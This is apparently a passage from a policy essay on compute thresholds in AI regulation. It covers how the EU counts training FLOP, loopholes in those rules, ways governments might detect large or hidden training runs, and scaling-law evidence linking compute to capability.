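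The formula leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which is small when the model is large and the passages are short. It also assumes that every token uses every parameter, but a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model had 600 billion parameters but used only 40 billion per token, entering the full 600 billion would give an answer fifteen times too high. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every token uses all the parameters. For other designs, a developer can multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Someone who has the design can do this fairly easily, but an outsider who knows only the advertised size can get an estimate that is far off.

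The count of training tokens also has to include repeats, because developers often use the same text more than once. One model on the Commission's list went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

### Counting from the chips

The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (the utilisation). The Commission does this for an image generator whose developer had published its training time as 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent, the chips performed about 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

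The developer had published the hours, but the Commission assumed the 50 per cent utilisation, which is the weak point of the method. It made the same assumption for a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours on faster H100 chips, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the formula for dense models, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. No other language model on the list had more than 36 trillion. It seems likelier that the chips ran well below half speed, or spent much of their time on work that the formula does not cover, than that this model had three times as many tokens. With 36 trillion tokens, the utilisation would have been about 16 per cent.

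Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two counts in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission that Heim co-wrote. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The researchers wanted developers to report both counts and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which would put each count within about 20 per cent of the official figure. The Commission instead lets a developer use any method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

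Errors of this size matter only close to a threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is within the permitted margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute in leading training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 equals about three months of growth.

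### What an auditor needs, and what the audit saves

To check a compute count based on the model, an auditor needs the model's design, including how many parameters each token uses, and a record of how many tokens the run processed. To check a count based on the chips, the auditor needs the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the utilisation logs and the number format the chips used. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers send regulators much the same information, and they would treat a wide gap between the two counts as a reason to investigate further. At the first stage, the Commission asks developers only for an estimate to two significant figures and a description of how they calculated it.

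An auditor can check compute without running the model or reading the training data. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out chips could confirm the amount from its own records without learning how its customer's model works. This makes compute unusual among the properties a regulator might ask about, since an outsider needs access to the model itself to measure capability.

Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities takes much more work than counting its training compute. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess what a model could do and whether people could control it, to involve outside experts, and to repeat the assessment if someone later found important new capabilities. They also urged companies and researchers to invest heavily in agreeing on methods, because none had yet become standard. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that a thorough evaluation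 should include fine-tuning the model and making other improvements to bring out its full capabilities. A tester who only asks the model questions may therefore miss a dangerous capability.

Two years after the white paper, the Commission said the supply of outside evaluators was still developing and warned that their methods might be inconsistent. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, partly because they doubted that the regulator could properly evaluate all the models above the lower threshold. They suggested aiming to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models. No one raised a similar concern about the time needed to check developers' compute calculations.

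Ordinary benchmark tests have become much easier to run. Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,000 model versions for a single paper, so a regulator could now screen finished models by benchmark score at modest cost. The Commission has left that option open. Measuring compute therefore saves a lot of money compared with evaluating weapons-related capabilities, but much less compared with running a standard exam. Its other advantage over the exam is that compute is harder to manipulate. As Heim and Koessler point out, a developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, whereas training with less compute normally makes it less capable.

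Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. A company that can pay this can presumably also pay for evaluations, so the low cost of counting compute mainly helps the regulator and the many companies that only need to confirm quickly that the rules do not apply to them.

### Which operations count

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe its effect, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be a burden. The largest fine-tuning share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. A year later, Heim wrote a study with Erben and colleagues that started from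 the opposite presumption, that all computation directly contributing to the final model's parameters should count unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They expected pre-training's share of the total to shrink.

The Commission uses two definitions. For the 10^23 line, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 line, the general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, which the Commission then applies to particular cases:

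| Computation | Part of the 10^25 total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other changes to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer then discards | Yes |
| Training of earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished or half-finished model | No |
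| Experiments whose only product is a lesson for the staff | No |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A count from the chips includes the repeated calculations that the last exclusion covers, so a developer that uses this method has to subtract them or accept a higher figure.

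The Commission decided to count all operations equally regardless of number format, an issue that had troubled Brundage and colleagues in 2020. This keeps the calculation simple, but a developer who switches to a shorter format can get more operations out of the same chips in the same time, so the reported compute rises while the cost stays the same. The Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, whereas *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that President Biden's order also covered integer operations. Read literally, the Act would not count training that used only integer arithmetic.

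A developer's failed experiments can use a lot of compute, but excluding them makes sense if the total is meant to indicate what the final model can do. The distinction between failed experiments and work that counts is a fine one. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find those ten. If it tests a way of generating examples, finds that the method fails and discards the results, it doesn't count any of that compute.

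Whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts also depends on who can access the data. The Commission leaves out publicly accessible data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other web text. However, this means a company could reduce its total by publishing the data it had generated. Erben and colleagues would instead count data that is specific to the model being trained. They would leave out a general set of questions and answers that other developers could reuse, but include material that depends on the model's current state and has little value elsewhere.

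Excluding distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's ability with much less compute. Suppose the larger model took 10^26 FLOP and the small one took 10^24, including generating the answers. The small model's total is 10^24, although it could not have become as good without the larger model's 10^26. If the developer had copied parameters from the larger model, the Commission would have counted all the compute behind them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat distillation as one of several loopholes in compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning, expanding existing models and using extra compute when the model is run. The Commission's rule on reused parameters appears to deal with expansion, at least when a single company does all the work.

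There is still a reasonable case for excluding the large model's training compute from a distilled model's total. A developer might distil dozens of small models from one large one, and adding 10^26 operations to each would put even those small enough to run on a phone in the same class as the large model. But without that compute, the total is a poor guide to how capable a distilled model is.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because most of the computation may go into the model's attempts at a task rather than into learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the games too,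 since they were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them. The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold also seems to include such attempts. For the 10^23 threshold, it is less clear whether an attempt "directly" contributes to a change in the parameters.

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out detailed accounts of activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of total compute, so that they don't have to track every small item. In their example, the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer the better of two answers, using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The average score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they acknowledge that training with this little compute can considerably improve particular capabilities, including ones that bear on serious risks.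 They would let the regulator demand an account of a small item when it has concerns about such improvements.

They also expect the rules to need frequent revision, since each new definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that fall just outside it. Counting the pre-training compute of a dense model takes little work, but a full count under the newer rules requires a company to keep records across many teams and methods and decide which of them belong in the total.

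### When someone else continues the training

Anderljung and colleagues proposed minimal rules on the open release of models somewhat below a threshold, in case another developer trained them further and took them over it. Later drafters put the duty on the second developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

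Under the European Commission's approach, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission preferred a proportion to a fixed number because the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat people who modify large models more strictly. It expected few modifications to reach the limit at first.

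The rule works well for large additions. If a company takes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24, the addition is well over a third of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider. It must also count the compute used to train the original model, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the stricter duties apply.

Two companies can together train a model past the compute threshold without either having to notify the Commission under the compute test. Suppose the first uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company finished below the threshold, and changes by an independent company do not count as part of the first model's development. The second company does not normally become a provider, because its addition is only 22 per cent of the original compute. A single modification could take a model to about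 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP this way, and a series of companies could go further. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, if it knows the model exists.

The Act also departs from the white paper's remedy by relaxing some rules for open-source models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and supplying it to companies that build on the models, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

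A regulator could instead decide whether a modified model counts as new by how much it has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) bases this decision on changes in behaviour. Those changes are closer to what regulators care about, but measuring them requires testing the model before and after it is modified.

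### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can do either calculation if the developer publishes the inputs, but developers often don't. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. So for more than a third of the candidates, full-time specialists in training compute could not confidently tell whether the model was above the threshold.

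Even less information was public about the newest training methods. Erben and colleagues wrote that China's DeepSeek was the only company with specialised reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its methods or how it divided up its compute. They had to base much of their advice on general lessons from limited data and on informal conversations with company employees.

An outsider with no figures for data or chips can try to estimate a model's training compute from its performance, using the relation between compute and benchmark scores in other models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this as a check and investigate models that do unusually well for their reported compute. But the check could not distinguish a company with a better algorithm from one that had under-reported its compute. A regulator that estimates compute from capability also gives up the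 main reason for preferring compute, which was to avoid having to measure capability first.

A regulator with access to the developer's records is in a much better position. The Commission can require companies to supply information and, since 2 August 2026, can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing from the week before those powers took effect, still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

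## Large training runs are hard to hide

Regulators can request records only from developers they know about, and a developer that meant to break the rules could report nothing. Early proponents of compute thresholds thought a state would still have a good chance of noticing a very large training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that such a run often takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. It adds that few developers can afford a run of this size, and that many rent their chips from a handful of cloud companies.

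Data, algorithms and finished models don't leave the traces that a large training run does. An employee can copy an algorithm in seconds, and the owner may never find out. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) noted that people could copy an illegally trained model in the same way and then run it on consumer chips. So a state has the best chance of detecting such a model while it is still being trained.

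Under a capability-based definition, an outside observer has nothing to look for, because satellite images can't show a model's skill at chemistry, for example. They can show a cluster's size, and so roughly how fast it could work, but not the total compute used to train a model. The cluster might be training one huge model or fifty small ones, or answering users' questions.

### Chips, megawatts and dollars

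Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 of these chips to finish in that time.

One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The rest of the server and the cooling also need power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or about 42 megawatts for 32,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 45 megawatts for 32,000 H100s.

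Building such a 42-megawatt site would cost about $1.1 billion at the price per megawatt of Meta's data centre in Ohio. TechSpot reported Epoch AI's estimate that Meta had spent $18 billion on that data centre, which draws about 691 megawatts, or $26 million per megawatt.

Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone". That is the cost of using the chips for one run. If an owner spread the $1.1 billion cost of buying them over four years, 90 days would account for about $70 million before electricity and staff, which roughly agrees with the estimate. A developer can rent the chips for something like $100 million, but the cloud company would then know about it, so a developer that wants nobody to know has to spend about a billion dollars on its own chips.

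The result depends heavily on the threshold and on the developer's patience:

| Training run | Time taken | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | One year | 7,900 | 10 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4 MW |

### What shows from outside

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed the ways of finding undeclared data centres and concluded that satellites can reliably detect those of about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100s) or more. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. One a tenth of the size has cooling similar to that of a hospital or hotel. The evidence for the cut-off is thin, because it comes from one image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

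By this measure, a state would probably detect the 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP. The same run spread over a year would be right at the limit of detection, and the run at the European threshold would be below it.

Electricity records also help identify large data centres. Estimates from 2023 put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for governments to check individually. Some other sites use similar amounts of electricity, including the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Below 10 megawatts there are many more sites to check, and a load of 100 kilowatts is hard to distinguish from those of millions of ordinary businesses.

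All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000 in the calculation. They also tried to narrow the possibilities by counting the supply of chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for about thirty clusters of 32,000.

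They add that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Agencies can also use human sources, such as the whistleblowers, leaks and interviews that Scher and Thiergart list. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest checking the records of firms that supply data centres with other specialised parts.

Large training runs are much harder for companies to hide than for governments. A company needs building permits, a grid connection and suppliers, all of which the state that wants to regulate it can monitor. A government hiding a cluster from other governments controls most of those records itself. The early proposals for thresholds in national law mainly depended on companies being unable to hide training runs from their own governments, while proposals for treaties depend on governments being unable to hide them from each other.

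### Shavit's plan for checking what the chips did

Finding a cluster does not reveal what it is used for. Shavit, at Harvard, wrote that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He proposed a system that would let a government check, without seeing the developer's data or model, that nobody had used a large stock of AI chips to break agreed rules.

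The system would start with records on the chip. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's parameters. At random times, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would copy that piece and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact numbers could produce. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other numbers just before the copy was made. An inspector who later read the hash would know that the chip had held a piece of a particular model, but not how the developer had trained it.

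To let an inspector verify a training run, the developer would keep a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspector would choose a few stretches between saved copies, repeat only that training, and check that the results nearly matched. Both sides would do this on an isolated cluster they trusted. A genuine transcript would reveal the total compute, the kind of data and the finished model's test scores. The same inspections could therefore enforce a rule about capability as easily as a compute threshold, so they do not by themselves favour defining regulated models by compute.

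Inspections would not catch a developer using chips that the inspectors didn't know about. Governments would therefore track each chip from the factory to its owner and record the owner in a directory. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, since one that took part in a forbidden run is enough. Suppose the run used a share *q* of an owner's chips, and each of those has a probability *w* of holding a fingerprint. A random check of *n* chips then misses the run with probability

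(1 − *qw*)^*n*

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP occupies about 4,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips for a year, so *q* is about 4 per cent, and *w* is about 95 per cent. Sixty checks over the year would have about a one in ten chance of missing the run. For a run the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would have to check about 24,000 chips to get the same odds. These odds apply to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that it did.

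Shavit estimated that runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would require 232,000 checks a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that much of this was not yet possible. Nobody had a secure way to prove a transcript genuine. Researchers had already fooled the existing methods, and a determined developer might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. The software on the chip could not distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners agreed to monitoring. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them.

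A cruder check has since become available. In most large runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm for a whole facility, and that hiding it is expensive. The meter also reacts to other work with a similar rhythm. The result covers synchronous training, in which the chips work in step. During reinforcement learning, the power drawn while a model attempts tasks may look more like that of ordinary use.

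### Asking the cloud companies

A developer that rents its chips cannot keep a training run entirely secret. Egan and Heim relied on this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer whose use passed a compute threshold, find out who ultimately owned that customer, and report customers that fitted a high-risk profile. One motive was a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. Renting also gives a government more control than a sale does, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

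Cloud companies could apply the threshold using their billing records, which already count chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, which they expected to affect only a handful of customers. Orders for thousands of chips for months usually go through a sales team, so the companies tend to know about them in advance. They could set alerts for other orders at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

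Egan and Heim acknowledged several weaknesses. A cloud company can't easily verify what a customer is doing, and the customer's chip-hours include experiments as well as the final run, so the total may be two to four times the true training compute. Customers could hide behind shell companies or divide their orders between suppliers. The suppliers could share information to catch this, but American competition law might hinder them. Suppliers might also ignore a duty to report, as American banks largely did with large cash payments for over a decade, until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

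The biggest gap is that some of the largest developers own their chips. Egan and Heim thought the scheme could extend to them, but a company that trains on its own cluster would just be self-reporting. The proposal is most useful against newcomers and foreign customers, who have to rent theirs.

### Spreading the work out

If a developer can split one training run across many sites, no single building has to stand out and no single cloud company has to see the total compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* uses this to argue against both compute thresholds and customer checks, though its author doubted that the extreme version of decentralized training would ever work and did not expect the leading companies to try it.

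The usual reply was that training cannot be spread efficiently across distant sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second, which is hard over long distances. This argument has since weakened. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that let each site work alone for longer and cut the exchanges between sites by up to a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections might be enough.

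Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says that decentralized training is probably feasible even at the frontier, and that the obstacle is gathering enough chips. By the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

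But a fixed legal threshold does not rise with the frontier. At twentyfold growth, training runs conducted over the internet would pass 10^26 FLOP in late 2027, and Epoch AI thought growth at this pace could last three to six years. The comparison with the frontier is reassuring about who will build the most capable models, but much less reassuring about whether a fixed threshold will apply only to large data centres.

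Such a run may not be secret, though. Existing networks recruit participants openly, and the state would struggle to decide which of several thousand people must report to it. Spreading the work from one site to eight also has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a distributed project would need more operations to build an equally good model and would reach the threshold sooner.

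Large companies have their own reason to link sites, since no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run across a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. Each site would be many times larger than the 42-megawatt cluster and no harder to see. Shavit's inspections would still apply as long as every site used chips in the directory.

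The objection is most serious for a developer that spreads training across many small sites of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Milton Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that the detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps improving.

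Better hardware has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would shrink the 42-megawatt cluster to about 10 megawatts after three years. The best response to both problems is to track the chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors who track each new chip from the factory don't need large numbers of chips to be in one place, but they would still have to find the chips that people already own.

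### Clusters of this size in 2026

Outsiders have become better at watching data centres. When Epoch AI opened its public database, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is good evidence that big sites are visible. It is little evidence of whether owners could hide one, because the researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, and few of the owners were hiding anything.

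Data centres are also now larger than the calculation assumed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The centre could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at the useful speed assumed above. It has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which could do the same in two or three days.

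A training run above the American thresholds therefore no longer needs its own building. It can be a short job in a known data centre, where satellites cannot distinguish it from other work. In 2023 a regulator might have hoped to infer a run from the existence of a cluster. Now it would need meters, inspections or the operator's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the proposals for these as unfinished.

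More kinds of company have such clusters, too. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. But overall, ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A regulator can still reach most of it through these five American companies, but the remaining 29 per cent is now very large.

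After the news that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, a commenter called backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, or might be already. By the calculation above, 32,000 H100s could have trained any of those models in 90 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of that size. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

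That figure falls as methods improve. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed the continued need for large resources among the assumptions behind their proposal. They wrote that if millions of people could one day build frontier models, regulators might have to put more effort into governing how people use the models and defending against dangerous uses.

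## More compute tends to mean more capability

A developer can plan and count a model's training compute, and a regulator has a fair chance of noticing a very large run. These advantages matter only if models trained with more compute are also more likely to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues argued that more compute lowers a model's loss, that a model with lower loss can do more things well, and that a model that can do more things is more likely to be able to do a dangerous one. In 2023, several years of experiments supported the first claim, while the second rested on a looser pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures that show how loose that pattern is.

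### From compute to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how testers calculate loss. For example, they give the model "I really like" and record the probability it assigns to the actual next word, "chocolate". They do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent, and 2.30 for one that always gave it 10 per cent.

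Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. But the relationship was regular, and some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The formula assumes that the developer trains a model of the right size for the compute budget.

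The largest of these models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Later in 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and its loss stayed close to the same curve. The loss can't keep falling this way forever, though, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word with certainty.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, built that limit into the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

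loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The 2020 paper had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, and that the biggest models of the day had been trained on far too little text.

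DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. As a test, it then trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). At six operations per parameter per token, Gopher took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10^23. The equation gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of text raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla also did better on real tasks, scoring 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam to Gopher's 60.

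The best argument for counting compute instead of parameters comes from comparing Gopher and Chinchilla. A law that covered models above 100 billion parameters would have caught Gopher and exempted the more capable Chinchilla, while a compute threshold would have treated them alike. Developers then followed Chinchilla's approach and trained smaller models on more text, so a parameter threshold would have missed more and more of the capable models.

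The comparison also counts slightly against compute as a measure of capability. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with nearly the same compute, but Chinchilla, the later model, scored more than seven points higher because it used its compute better. The gains from extra compute also shrink. The equation implies that training Chinchilla with ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, would have cut its loss by about 4 per cent, not 11. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found mistakes in the equation's fitted numbers in 2024, but with their corrections Chinchilla still comes out ahead of Gopher, by a smaller margin.

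Most of the public evidence for this first step still comes from experiments of that period. OpenAI has published a chart of its recent models' loss by date, but Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without that version, outsiders cannot tell whether the largest models of 2026 still follow any of these curves.

### Appendix B and its caveats

Appendix B of the white paper draws on this research. Anderljung and colleagues wrote there that adding compute had reliably improved models at the tasks developers trained them for, and at many similar ones. They expected added compute to account for a significant part of progress over the following years. They accepted that compute might not be able to keep growing so fast, in which case it would matter less. Even then, they expected the most capable models to use very large amounts of compute.

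A compute threshold requires only that the most capable models lie above it. Regulators don't need to know why those models are capable, so the case for a threshold doesn't depend on the stronger claim that compute drives progress.

A more serious caveat in the appendix is that loss does not reliably predict how well a model will do at any particular task. One reason is emergent abilities. Another is inverse scaling, where models get worse at a task as they grow. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest to find examples. One winning task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, presumably because they had learned the usual value more firmly. Another task asks the model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models tended to finish it the usual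 way.

Some of these results did not hold at larger scale. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on a model with five times more training compute than any in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell with size and then recovered. Inverse scaling was also rare enough that the organisers had to offer prize money to find examples. It casts doubt on forecasts about single tasks but gives little reason to doubt that bigger models are better overall.

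Owen (2024) measured that difference in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, a study of eleven model families across five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used the smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Unfortunately, a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen needs a prediction for an individual task.

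### The loss curves of 2026

In a November 2026 essay, Pachocki made the case for the second step, from loss to capability. The essay describes pre-training as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. On this view, the many later techniques that make a model useful mostly harness intelligence it already has. Prediction plausibly requires a kind of understanding, because a model can't reliably guess the last line of a proof without picking up some mathematics.

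The essay's figures give some support to this. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary, lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities for the right token of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. So a model that was only moderately better at prediction could do mathematics that its predecessors could not.

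Problems arise when one compares loss with a broad measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, made this comparison in December for both companies' models. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. The calculation uses no information about compute, so any relationship between compute and the score is not built into the index.

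A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists many of the values:

| Company | Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
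| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

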